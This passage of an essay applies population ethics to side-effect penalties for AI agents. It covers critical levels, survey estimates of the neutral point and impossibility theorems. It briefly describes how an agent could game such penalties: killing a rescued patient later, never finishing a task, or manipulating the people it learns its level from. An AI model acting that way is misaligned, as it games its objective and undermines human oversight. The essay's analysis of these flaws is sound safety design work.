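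Designers could avoid these sequences by comparing whole plans with inaction from the start of the task. Broome makes a similar point about public health, where a decision needs only the difference between two complete outcomes and no date for each harm. But this fixed baseline leaves some people unprotected. If an agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died at once, the patient still dies in the inaction baseline. The agent could therefore kill the patient later without penalty, much as the robot put the rescued vase back on the belt. If the baseline reset after the cure, killing the patient with 6 units of welfare still to come would carry a penalty of 6.

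## How the critical level could be set

The scores so far assume a welfare scale on which zero represents a neutral life. The reward functions that designers give to agents have no such zero, so someone must define it before choosing between critical levels such as 0 and 3.

### A zero that nobody chose

In Craft-World, the grid game that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used, each agent loses a point for every step, so all returns are negative. The second agent ends with −33 if it can build its box and −123 if it can't. An absent agent scores 0, so under a plain sum its absence is 33 points better than its success.

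A larger caring coefficient makes this worse. Suppose the first agent could lock the entrance before the second arrived. It would take up to 4 extra steps to do so with a coefficient of 0.1 on the second agent's return, and up to 17 with a coefficient of 0.5.

Adding a constant to the second agent's return would change nothing in the experiment, but it would change every comparison with absence.

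| Constant added | Never there | There, builds its box | There, locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −33 | −123 |
| 100 | 0 | 67 | −23 |
| 150 | 0 | 117 | 27 |

With 100, the agent's presence is good if it can do its task and bad if it can't, which seems sensible. With 150, even a locked-out agent is better than no agent. The second agent would behave identically in all three rows, so we can't tell which row is right by watching it play. Adding a constant c has the same effect as setting the critical level at −c on the original scale.

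Designers also have to add the constant only once per agent. If they added 2 points to every step, each step would earn a net point, and an agent could raise its return by wandering.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed a closely related problem. Their agent receives the others' expected return only when it finishes, so if that return is negative, it can avoid the loss by never finishing. They proved that this can't happen if the agent doesn't discount, loses points at every step and is able to finish, because it would then lose infinitely many points by going on forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that loses one point per step forever has a total loss of only 100. Suppose the agent needs 24 steps and the next one needs 33. If the weight on the next agent is above about 3.5 (it was 10 in their doll experiment), the first agent does best by never finishing, so the next one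 never starts.

### What a level presupposes

A critical level of 3 means nothing until designers have settled four other things:

- Comparable welfare. A 6 for one person has to mean the same as a 6 for another. According to *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), researchers routinely average life-satisfaction scores as if this held and every point were worth the same.
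- A neutral life at zero. Blackorby and colleagues note that the economist Partha Dasgupta gives a neutral life a negative number. If that number were −10, a critical level of 0 would be 10 units above neutrality.
- A unit. If designers convert scores out of 10 into scores out of 100, the level has to rise from 3 to 30.
- A time span. A level for one year of life and a level for a whole life are different quantities, and a positive level subtracted every year rewards an agent for shortening lives.

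Most wellbeing research doesn't need the neutral point, the score equivalent to non-existence. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues explain that comparability and equal steps are enough for analyses that concern only the quality of lives, but that trading quality against quantity also requires the neutral point. They describe the evidence on all three requirements as critically scarce.

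### A level somewhat above neutrality

Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above neutrality because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. This argument doesn't determine how far above neutrality the level should be, since 0.01 avoids Parfit's version of the conclusion just as well as 5 does. *Is the value of humanity increasing?* (Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonré, 2012) adds that the level shouldn't be so high that it rules out lives that are manifestly worth living. That still leaves a wide range of possible levels, and the three economists find it hard to imagine a wide consensus on the value of living.

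A planner's choices could narrow the gap. With 100 units of a resource, the planner chose 50 people at a critical level of 0 and 35 at a level of 3, and the level can also be calculated from the choice. If someone with x units has welfare 10 − 10/x, giving everyone x units implies c = 10 − 20/x. Choosing 40 people gives each person 2.5 units, which implies a level of 2. Designers could therefore show officials several housing schemes for one site and calculate the level from the scheme they pick.

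Blackorby and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a planner's choices fit a critical-level formula exactly when the chosen population grows in proportion to the resource. This gives a test of whether the planner's answers are coherent. Suppose an official would house 40 people with 100 units and 60 people with 200. The first choice implies a critical level of 2 and the second a level of 4, so no single level fits both. Even a consistent official may prefer a smaller scheme because of parking or noise, and designers would then mistake a view about the neighbourhood for a view about the value of lives.

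### Asking people where zero is

Surveys are the most direct way to find the neutral point. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column applies each estimate to someone who reports a 5 every year for 80 years.

| What the researchers asked | Neutral point | Respondents | Lifetime welfare at a steady 5 |
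|---|---|---|---|
| When is life worse than dying? | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 355 |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 1.26 | 79, UK | 299 |
| How many years would you trade for better ones? | 2.00 | 75, UK | 240 |
| Which policies to save people from dying are better? | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 209 |
| When would you rather be alive than dead? | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 201 |
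| Which policies to save people from non-existence are better? | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 197 |
| Where do satisfied and dissatisfied balance? | 5.30 | 128, UK | −24 |
| What is minimally acceptable for an extra year? | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | −84 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. But the same imaginary life counts as very good under one wording and bad under another, and the average hides this disagreement about what the question means. The British Treasury's guidance also has little evidence for its figure of 2, which comes from the study with 75 respondents. Dupret and Plant report that this study isn't available anywhere.

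The neutral point on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale could instead be chosen by argument. The midpoint, 5, is a plausible choice because someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life presumably has a wellbeing of zero. But many people worldwide report less than 5, and this choice would imply that extending their lives is bad for them. If the neutral point were 0, no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony. Any number in between looks ad hoc.

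Their most useful suggestion is that the neutral point depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, a life is neutral when its happiness and unhappiness balance, and 5 on a happiness scale is the natural choice. If wellbeing is people's own judgement of their lives, they may be entitled to say where their own neutral point lies. These two views can be compatible, since a life satisfaction of 2 may be the level at which people expect their happiness and unhappiness to balance.

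All of this locates the zero of the scale but doesn't settle the critical level, because someone can agree that a life is neutral for the person living it and still think that adding it makes the world better or worse. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 people about adding one person at a neutral level of happiness. The average answer was 4.23, slightly on the better side of the midpoint, 4, which gives no support to a positive critical level.

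### Watching people decide who exists

Choices may be better evidence than opinions. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, had 115 British adults divide a budget between two imaginary groups. Everyone in the groups would live for 80 years, with health between 0, the worst the participant could imagine, and 100. In the first ten rounds both groups existed. In the other twelve, the second group existed only if the participant decided to create it. Since length of life never varied, the formula they fitted to each participant comes down to

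W = Nᵇ × (h − τ)

Here N is the number of people and h is their average health, adjusted down for inequality. The exponent b is 1 for someone who maximizes total welfare and 0 for someone who maximizes the average. The threshold τ is what Allanson and Robson call the critical level. When N is fixed, neither b nor τ affects the best choice, so the first ten rounds contain no information about them.

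An earlier version of *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026) estimated a threshold of zero for 45.6% of participants and a positive one for 54.4%. The largest group, 39.2%, maximized total welfare with a threshold of zero. The peer-reviewed version reports the same largest group and the same wide spread of views.

These thresholds can't be put straight into a penalty. For someone who maximizes the average (b = 0), τ lowers the score of every outcome by the same amount, so it has no effect on any choice. Yet Allanson and Robson report a positive threshold for 94.1% of these people. The percentages correspond to 79 participants, 17 of whom maximize the average. Excluding those 17 turns a majority for a positive threshold into a majority for zero (35 of 62).

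A threshold of zero also does not mean a critical level of zero. Nearly all the participants disliked inequality, and the typical one disliked it intensely. For someone with the median aversion to inequality, b = 1 and τ = 0, adding one person to a large group whose health is 60 is an improvement only if the newcomer's health is above about 54. A less healthy newcomer lowers the adjusted average by enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra person. This participant's critical level is therefore about 54, and it changes with the health of everyone else.

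The experiment also can't show whether people have a yearly or a lifetime level in mind. A threshold of 20 could mean 20 for each year lived or 1,600 for a whole life, which are equivalent for someone who lives 80 years. But 40 years at a health of 30 total 1,200, which is 400 above the yearly level's total of 800 and 400 below the lifetime level.

### Levels in dollars

Economists who study poverty have applied critical levels to real populations, using consumption in place of welfare. In *Is global social welfare increasing?*, Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonre (2014) asked whether the world of 2005 was better than that of 1990, given that it held many more people, some of them very poor. They looked for the range of critical levels over which the answer stays the same, rather than choosing one level.

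In a small example of the method, a population with incomes of 1 and 5 grows into one with incomes of 2, 3 and 6. The method adds an imaginary person at the critical level to the smaller population, so that both have three people. If the level is 3, the smaller population's incomes become 1, 3 and 5. The larger population is then at least as well off at every position from poorest to richest, so it ranks higher however much weight the poor get. The same holds for any lower level. If the level is 3.5, the smaller population is better off at the middle position, and the ranking starts to depend on how much weight each position gets.

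In one analysis of real data, the world had improved for every critical level up to $1,248 of consumption per person per year. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the limit was $147, or about 40 cents a day. At higher critical levels, some reasonable weightings imply that population growth made things worse.

These numbers mark the limits within which a conclusion holds. Nobody has proposed $147 as the point at which a life starts to add value, and a dollar scale doesn't identify a neutral life. The method is still useful, because an agent can compute the critical level at which its preferred plan changes and compare it with the levels people seriously defend. The preference between Plan 1 and Plan 2 changes at 3. If those levels are all above 3 or all below it, the agent can choose between the plans without an exact critical level.

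A critical level set in dollars would also count most heavily against the poor. An agent's penalty would treat the birth of a child who will consume less than that level as damage, whatever the child's life is like. Cockburn and colleagues quote a contributor to an online debate who objected that "most people in the third world are very happy to exist indeed".

### Separate levels for other species

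An agent that manages a farm or nature reserve constantly changes animal populations. Blackorby and colleagues assume a lower critical level for animals than for humans because humans care about their past and future as parts of one life. *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* (Cato and Ishida, 2022) examines the consequences of giving each species its own level.

Suppose the critical level is 3 for humans and 0 for mice. Forty extra mice at welfare 0.1 then cancel the harm in Plan 1. Raising the level for mice to 1 prevents this, but adding ten mice at 0.1 now has a penalty of 9. Adding a person at −5 has a penalty of 8, so an agent forced to choose would create the miserable person rather than the mice. Cato and Ishida prove that if the levels differ and neither is negative, either enough barely contented animals are better than any human population, or one human with a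 bad life is better than a large enough number of contented animals.

They think we should accept the second, and they doubt that the human level should be higher. Imagine a species exactly like us but with much weaker minds. If greater capacities justify a higher level, then adding a life with a given welfare could make the world better if it belonged to that species and worse if it belonged to ours. They find this quite implausible. They also consider ranking outcomes by human welfare first and using animal welfare only to break ties. This avoids both conclusions but could be called speciesist. If a side-effect penalty used this ranking, the slightest loss to a human would outweigh any amount of animal suffering.

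Their proof allows critical levels to differ between species because it treats individuals alike only within each species. Nothing in the proof depends on the groups being species, so the same formula would also allow one level for residents and another for foreigners, which should worry designers.

### Letting people choose their own

Under a further proposal, variable critical-level utilitarianism, each person chooses the critical level for their own life, at zero or above, and the formula subtracts it from that person's welfare. This fits the idea that people are the judges of their own lives, and nobody has to accept a level chosen by someone else.

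The total then depends heavily on people's temperaments. If the four newcomers in Plan 2 all choose a level of 0, they contribute 12 to the total, three times the harm to the first person. If they all choose 6, they add 12 to the penalty. People who are glad to exist will tend to choose low levels, and if everyone does, the result is the total view again, with the credit for births that a positive level was meant to limit.

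One objection is that any positive level still makes some good lives count as losses, so the formula will sometimes rank a bad life above several good ones. Defenders reply that people can adjust their levels to the options. If the choice is between one person at welfare 2 and a different person at −5 with a level of 0, the formula ranks the first person's life higher as long as they choose a level below 7. But if there are nine people at 2, their levels must average less than about 2.56, so the right level for each depends on how many others there are and what levels they choose.

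A bigger obstacle for a penalty is that the newcomers don't exist when the agent decides, so it has to predict the levels they would choose. An agent that can influence who is born, or how children grow up, could favour people who would choose low levels.

### What an error costs

If an agent adds k people and removes r, raising the critical level by e raises the net penalty by e × (k − r), before any floor at zero is applied. An error in the level therefore has no effect when the population size stays the same, and its effect grows with the size of the net change.

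If a plan lowers one resident's welfare by 4 and leads to one birth at a welfare of 3.2, the penalty is 3.8 with a critical level of 3 and 4.8 with a level of 4. Either number is a tolerable measure of what happened. If the plan instead leads to a thousand births at 3.2, the penalty is zero with a level of 3 and 804 with a level of 4. The plan then breaks even at a level of 3.196, compared with 3.2 if the resident had lost nothing, so the harm to the resident has practically no influence on the result.

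Designers who are unsure of the critical level can average the penalty over the candidate levels. Before the floor is applied, this gives the same result as using the average level. It doesn't help much here, because with equal chances of 3 and 4 the penalty for the thousand births is 304, which is far from right whichever level is correct. That error is a better reason to use a range of levels than the difficulty of choosing one.

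An error in the neutral point matters more than an error of the same size in a lifetime level, because it is counted again for every year of life. The estimates of 2.39 and 2.54 come from the same survey, which asked about saving people from dying in one case and from non-existence in the other. Over an 80-year life they differ by 12 units, or 12,000 units for a thousand births. On the same scale, killing someone with 30 years to come at a life satisfaction of 7 is a loss of about 135 units. The change in wording would therefore shift the penalty by about as much as ninety such deaths.

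Changing the neutral point also changes the penalty for each death, whereas changing the critical level doesn't as long as the dead stay in the population. Dupret and Plant calculate that saving a person who would live another 30 years at a welfare level of 7 is worth 60 units if the neutral point is 5 and 150 if it is 2. An injury that lowers that person's welfare from 7 to 5 for the rest of their life is a loss of 60 units in both cases. With a neutral point of 5, the agent would therefore have no preference between injuring the person and killing them.

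### Who should decide

An agent might learn the critical level from human feedback, but designers would have to ask about births directly. Most feedback compares outcomes that contain the same people, and every critical level fits such data equally well. In the simplest form, each answer about a birth sets a bound on the level. If someone would accept a welfare loss of 1 to bring about a life with welfare 5, their answer implies a level of at most 4. If they would refuse a loss of 3 for the same life, it implies a level of at least 2. A few hundred answers could be enough to estimate the level that a group's answers imply, but the surveys suggest that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. A model trained on one wording would reproduce the answers to that wording with high confidence.

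Averaging survey answers to set the critical level is a political choice. Dupret and Plant think an average of public opinion suits the view that wellbeing is life satisfaction better than the view that it is happiness. If wellbeing is happiness, most respondents could be wrong. The respondents also all exist already, so they would suffer from crowding, and the people whose existence is in question have no vote. For a housing agency or a health service, an accountable public body is probably the least bad choice to set the level, and the Treasury's neutral point is a precedent. The body should publish its reasons and data, which are missing for the Treasury's figure, and show how the results change with the level chosen.

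The critical level should be set before the agent begins its task. If the agent keeps learning the level from people, it has an incentive to change their minds. If its plan adds a thousand births, lowering their answers by 0.1 units reduces the penalty by 100, enough to offset 25 harms the size of the one in Plan 1.

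## Which impossibility theorems still apply to a penalty

The choice of critical level determines which objection the penalty will face, but no choice avoids every objection. Several proofs in population ethics establish this for rankings of outcomes. Each shows that no ranking can meet all of a set of conditions that look hard to deny. These proofs might not apply to a penalty, because a penalty doesn't have to rank every possible outcome.

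### Four conditions and a cycle

Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, his doctoral thesis, proves that no ranking of populations meets these four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- Quality: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. For some larger number of people at the lowest level, moving everybody to the middle level is at least as good.
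- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.
- Dominance Addition: raising everyone's welfare and also adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make an outcome worse.

The exact version requires only two ranges of positive welfare, one starting at the lowest positive level and the other anywhere above it, so it doesn't depend on what "very high" and "very low" mean.

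Suppose that ten people at 100 are the population that Quality promises, and that welfare up to 3 is very low. The proof uses four outcomes:

| Outcome | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| B | 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 |
| C | 1,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,000 people at 3 |

By Dominance Addition, B is not worse than A, since the ten have gained and the newcomers have lives worth living. By Inequality Aversion, C is at least as good as B, since the two have the same total welfare and everyone in C is equally well off. (Someone who thinks 990 gainers are too few can use a larger number, since the condition guarantees that some number is large enough.) By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C. By Quality, A is at least as good as D. So A is better than C, and therefore better than B, which Dominance Addition ruled out.

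Huemer defends the repugnant conclusion using the same steps and rejects Quality. The theorem does not determine which condition to reject. The plain sum violates Quality, since D has a total of 3,000 and A only 1,000. With a critical level of 3, A scores 970 and B scores −1,000, which violates Dominance Addition.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, reduces the proof to three lines and identifies an assumption it relies on, that small steps connect any two welfare levels. This assumption is part of what makes Inequality Aversion plausible. If the difference between 101 and 2 were infinitely more important than the difference between 2 and 1, no number of people rising from 1 to 2 could make up for ten people falling from 101 to 2. A penalty that adds up ordinary numbers can't represent such a difference, because enough small amounts always exceed a large one.

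### Doing without Dominance Addition

Many philosophers reject Dominance Addition, as defenders of a positive critical level must. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, also from 2000, does without it. The theorem requires a ranking to avoid the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and a third, anti-egalitarian conclusion, that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. It adds three principles:

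- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- Addition: if adding some people who are worse off than everyone else makes things worse, then adding a larger number who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

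To see the conflict, suppose n = 1 is enough. In the table, each outcome is at least as good as the one above it.

| Outcome | Who exists | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at 100, 2 at 4 | |
| 2 | 11 at 100, 1 at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 3 | 11 at 100, 1,100 at 1 | no sadistic conclusion |
| 4 | 1,111 at 2 | no anti-egalitarian conclusion, since outcome 3 averages 1.98 |
| 5 | 10 at 100, 1,101 at 3 | Dominance, which makes it strictly better |

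Outcome 5 is therefore better than outcome 1, but the remaining conditions imply that outcome 1 is at least as good as outcome 5. If the ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion, some very happy population, say ten people at 100, is at least as good as 1,111 people at 4. Those 1,111 people are at least as good as outcome 5, which is unequal and averages 3.87, so the ten people at 100 are also at least as good as outcome 5. If outcome 1 were worse than outcome 5, it would also be worse than the ten people alone, which means that adding two people at 4 made things worse. Adding 1,101 people at 3 instead would be at least as bad, so outcome 1 would be at least as good as outcome 5, which is a contradiction.

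The familiar formulas violate different conditions. Critical-level and number-dampened rankings imply the sadistic conclusion. The worst-off rule violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because no number of excellent lives can make up for one life slightly below zero. The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a ranking that gives the most weight to the best-off person, which implies the anti-egalitarian conclusion. If the second person counts half as much as the first, a pair at 12 and 7 scores 15.5, while a pair both at 10 scores only 15.

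This proof needs a complete ranking, but a closely related one in Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999) allows some populations to be non-comparable. It replaces the condition of avoiding the sadistic conclusion with Non-Sadism, the requirement that adding any number of people with positive welfare be at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare.

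Accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, gives a theorem that replaces the condition of avoiding the repugnant conclusion with that of avoiding the very repugnant conclusion, which is harder to accept. This is the claim that, for any population of very happy people and any number of people with terrible lives, those terrible lives together with enough barely good ones are better than the happy population. The plain sum implies this. A net penalty that used the sum would let an agent take ten people from 100 to −100 without a penalty, provided that the agent also brought 2,000 people into existence at 1. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of Arrhenius's theorem and proved a slightly weaker version, in which the unaffected population may depend on how many terrible lives there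 are and how bad they are. The sum implies the very repugnant conclusion whether or not the theorem holds.

### A conflict among five conditions

Sakamoto proves that five conditions conflict, and three of them are so mild that almost every formula meets them. Minimal equity requires an equal distribution to be at least as good as an unequal one with the same people and total welfare. Minimal increasing requires higher welfare to be better when comparing populations of the same size in which everyone has equal welfare. The third requires at least one population to have a critical level.

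The two demanding conditions strengthen the requirements to avoid the sadistic and repugnant conclusions. Strong avoidance of the weak sadistic conclusion means that if one group is at least as good as another, adding it to any population is at least as good as adding the other to that population, and better if the group is better. Avoidance of the weak repugnant conclusion means that there is no welfare level such that, for any population, however happy, a large enough population at that level would be better.

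The proof is short because the first demanding condition is equivalent to existence independence, the axiom that lets an agent ignore everyone its choice doesn't affect. So if one population has a critical level, every population has the same one. Suppose it is 3, and start with ten people at 100. Adding 961 people at 3 leaves the outcome equally good. Sharing the total welfare equally among all 971 gives each just under 4, which is at least as good. Raising everyone to exactly 4 is better still. So 971 people at 4 are better than ten at 100, and the same construction works for any other starting population.

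Designers who want the agent to ignore strangers must accept a penalty under which enough newcomers slightly above the critical level can offset any harm. Setting the level very high ensures that these newcomers have good lives, but then one person at the level ranks above a million people just below it. Blackorby and colleagues had found a similar conflict in 2001 among independence, nonnegative critical levels, and avoidance of both original conclusions.

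Sakamoto's paper gives several ways to avoid both original conclusions, but with consequences that he finds unacceptable. One formula adds a bounded function of total welfare to the geometric mean, which it sets to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. The formula satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and a preference for transfers from rich to poor. However, adding one person with a neutral life to a galaxy of trillions of happy people removes most of the galaxy's value. With the arctangent as the bounded function, the net penalties for the three plans are 0.79, 1.46 and zero. Plan 3 has no net penalty because removing the person at welfare 2 raises the geometric mean from 4.93 to 6.

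Another of his rankings violates continuity because it compares bad lives first and uses good lives only to break ties, so preventing one life at −0.01 matters more than any improvement among people whose lives are good. A third has no critical levels and ranks every smaller population above every larger one, so an agent using it as an aggregator would gain from each person it removed.

### Net penalties and the cut at zero

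Since the baseline score is fixed, a net penalty ranks outcomes in exactly the order of its aggregator, and the theorems carry over as long as the outcomes in the proof are worse than the baseline. Take a baseline of twenty people at 200. All four outcomes in the cycle are worse than this under each of the following formulas, and with β = 1 the penalties are:

| Aggregator | A: 10 at 100 | B: 10 at 101, 990 at 1 | C: 1,000 at 2 | D: 1,000 at 3 | Condition violated |
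|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 198 | 198 | 197 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 3 | 2,970 | 4,940 | 4,940 | 3,940 | Dominance Addition |
| Range 0 to 4, permissive | 2,960 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Quality |
| Range 0 to 4, cautious | 3,000 | 5,920 | 5,920 | 4,920 | Dominance Addition |

An agent that sums welfare would prefer an outcome with a thousand people at welfare 3 to one with ten people at 100. An agent using a critical level of 3 would accept a penalty of almost 2,000 to avoid making those ten people slightly happier and adding 990 people who are glad to be alive.

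Cutting the penalty off at zero affects only outcomes that score above the baseline. If the baseline is the town of three people at 10, 6 and 2, all four outcomes have a higher total, so under the sum all four have a penalty of zero. The cycle disappears because every comparison is now a tie, including the one between C and D, even though they have the same number of people and everyone in D is better off. Arrhenius observes that a ranking on which all populations are equally good satisfies all his conditions except Egalitarian Dominance. The cut at zero produces that ranking for everything above the baseline.

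Designers can reasonably leave the ranking of improvements to the task reward, but the agent acts on the task reward minus the penalty, and this combined score is a complete ranking of outcomes. If the task reward is the same in C and D, the agent has no reason to choose the better one. If the task reward depends on how people fare, the combined score is itself an aggregator, and the theorems apply to it.

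### A fixed list of people

The loss-only penalty for a fixed list of people looks most likely to avoid the impossibility theorems, because newcomers with good lives never affect it. It satisfies Dominance Addition because raising the welfare of the people on the list and adding others with good lives has no penalty. It also satisfies Quality, since any population in which nobody on the list has lost anything is at least as good as every other.

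In exchange, the penalty violates Egalitarian Dominance, because it treats a thousand newcomers at welfare 2 and a thousand at welfare 20 as equally good. Arrhenius raises the same objection to three views that count only some people: those alive now, those who will actually exist, and those who will exist whatever anyone decides. Each view treats any two populations as equally good if they consist entirely of people it doesn't count, all with good lives. Adding a penalty for creating bad lives doesn't change this, since all these lives are good.

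The list also violates Inequality Aversion. If each of the ten people on it falls from 20 to 19, the penalty is 10, and raising any number of newcomers from 1 to 19 cannot reduce it. Designers who chose the list to prevent newcomers' gains from offsetting harm to the people on it have already accepted this violation. They need not accept the tie between 2 and 20, because the penalty could favor newcomers at 20 over the same number at 2 without harming anyone on the list.

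One repair is to count newcomers too, but less than people on the list, as the economist Partha Dasgupta suggested. Arrhenius shows why this brings back the original problem. If existing people count twice as much, for example, ten of them at welfare 100 count for 2,000, so 2,001 new people at welfare 1 outweigh them. More generally, whenever a choice affects only newcomers, the designers need a rule for ranking populations of newcomers, and every such rule is subject to the theorems. The designers could instead use newcomers' welfare only to break ties among options that are equally good for the list. The theorems would still apply to those ties, but gains to newcomers could never outweigh harm to people on the list, so this would be a better penalty than Dasgupta's scheme.

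Defining the list as everyone who will actually exist creates a different problem. Suppose an energy policy makes today's people slightly better off and leads to the birth of others whose lives are terrible. If an agent adopts the policy, those others are on the list and adopting it was wrong. If the agent rejects it, they never exist, and everyone on the list would have gained from the policy. The penalty for the policy therefore depends on whether the agent adopts it, so the agent can't decide by forecasting its own choice.

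### Ranges

A critical range escapes in a more principled way. With a range from 0 to 4, the scores of the four outcomes at the two ends are:

| Critical level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 960 | −2,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |

A is non-comparable with both B and D. The repugnant conclusion doesn't follow, because D isn't better than A, and Dominance Addition holds, because B isn't worse than A. Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion also hold. The theorem still applies, since Arrhenius never assumed a complete ranking. Quality fails because it requires A to be at least as good as D, and the two are non-comparable.

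How serious this failure is depends on why someone accepted Quality. Anyone who only wanted to avoid the repugnant conclusion still avoids it. But *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* doubts that there is a satisfactory reason, based on welfare alone, why a population with very high welfare should be non-comparable with one whose lives are barely worth living. Rabinowicz's account of permissible preferences is one candidate, though it grounds the range in what people may reasonably prefer and not in welfare itself.

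A penalty no longer escapes the theorems once designers turn the range into a number, because the permissive and cautious rules both produce complete rankings. As the earlier table of penalties shows, the permissive rule violates Quality and the cautious rule violates Dominance Addition. The permissive rule also violates Dominance Addition when the population has shrunk, because it then uses the top of the range. If ten people at 100 replace the twenty people at 200, the penalty is 2,960. Raising the ten to 101 and adding five people at 1 increases the penalty to 2,965.

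### Agents that work on a small scale

Perhaps none of this matters to an agent that manages one building. Quality and Inequality Aversion both concern arbitrarily large populations, and the proofs rely on this. For example, if an agent can't bring about a population of more than 333 people, the plain sum ranks ten people at welfare 100 above any population it could create at welfare 3 or below, because the first total is 1,000 and the second is at most 999. The agent can never violate Quality in this example.

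*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the related possibility that, given the facts of climate change, every population ranking supports the same climate policy. The puzzles would then not matter in practice, however hard they are in theory.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, rejects the small-scale reply. He accepts that present systems have lower stakes, but argues that the tensions behind the paradoxes already arise in ordinary bureaucracies and decision tools. A system that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility against one another. Human oversight helps only up to a point, since people overlook ethical principles, make chains of decisions with bad results, and tend not to question the tools that advise them.

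His reply works better for some formulas than for others. A critical level of 3 violates Dominance Addition with only seven people, in the plan that raises all three residents by 1 and adds four people at 1. The average also violates it with as few people. The plain sum escapes the theorem when the numbers are small, but four newcomers are enough to cancel the harm in Plan 2. None of the four conditions forbids this, because they concern which outcomes are better and place no limit on offsetting harm to a particular person. A designer of a small agent should therefore worry less about the theorems than about problems that arise even with few people.

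Scale also depends on how many copies of an agent are running. If a thousand buildings each use one copy, each copy may affect only a dozen births, far fewer than in the cases the proofs use. Together the copies can change a city's population by thousands, but no single copy's penalty measures the total.

### Learning the objective from people

Eckersley argues that an agent that learns its objective from human judgements is still subject to the theorems if that objective gives every outcome a score. The scores form a complete ranking, which must violate one of the conditions at every stage of training. The preferences of the people who provide the judgements may well form a cycle. Shown one pair of outcomes at a time, they may prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D.

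A common kind of reward model gives each outcome a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how likely people are to prefer one outcome to the other. If people always choose in the direction of the cycle, and the designers ask about each pair equally often, the best fit gives all four outcomes the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, including the one between a thousand people at 2 and a thousand at 3, about which nobody has any doubt. If the designers ask about some pairs more often than others, the model fits those pairs better, so the choice of questions affects which condition the model violates.

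Eckersley adds that learning from the preferences of people alive today may commit an agent to a person-affecting view without anybody intending it, since future people can't state their preferences.

Eckersley also considers combining the competing aims by an exchange rate, such as total welfare plus a thousand times the average. For a thousand people, raising everyone's welfare by one unit adds a thousand to each part. For a billion people, it adds a billion to the total and still only a thousand to the weighted average, so the average barely matters. A "parliament" of moral theories that vote or bargain also needs exchange rates and doesn't avoid the theorems. He thinks that, given the lack of political agreement, it would be irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a system. He proposes making the objective itself uncertain.

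### What uncertainty can achieve

Eckersley first considers uncertainty in the form of a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes undecided, as critical ranges do. He proves that leaving only one comparison undecided is never enough to resolve a cycle of conditions. Suppose the conditions require w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃ ≤ w₄ and w₄ ≤ w₁, where ≤ means "no better than" and at least one step is strict. If only the last comparison is undecided, the other three still give w₁ ≤ w₄ by transitivity, which contradicts the assumption that w₁ and w₄ are undecided. At least two comparisons must therefore be undecided. The range from 0 to 4 leaves exactly two undecided, A with B and A with D.

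This proof counts a condition as only partly satisfied whenever the ranking leaves the comparison undecided. The proof doesn't settle what an agent should do when it has to choose between non-comparable outcomes. Eckersley admits that none of the options he lists, such as waiting, asking a human supervisor or choosing at random, is ideal.

The second form is a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than the other. One way to understand this is that a correct complete ranking exists but nobody knows which it is. Eckersley proves that for a cycle of n conditions, any assignment of probabilities leaves at least one condition with a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one of the conditions, so the n chances of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/n.

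For the four-condition theorem, the bound is 25%. If designers give a probability of 40% to the total view, 35% to a critical level of 3 and 25% to the average view, the chance of violating Quality is 40% and the chance of violating Dominance Addition is 60%. There is no chance of violating the other two conditions. To reach the minimum of 25% for each condition, designers would have to give some probability to rankings that almost nobody believes. For example, they would need a 25% probability that a thousand people at welfare level 2 are at least as good as the same number at level 3. If they are certain of Egalitarian Dominance, the bound for the remaining three conditions rises to a third. If they are also certain of Inequality Aversion, the bound for the remaining two rises to a half.

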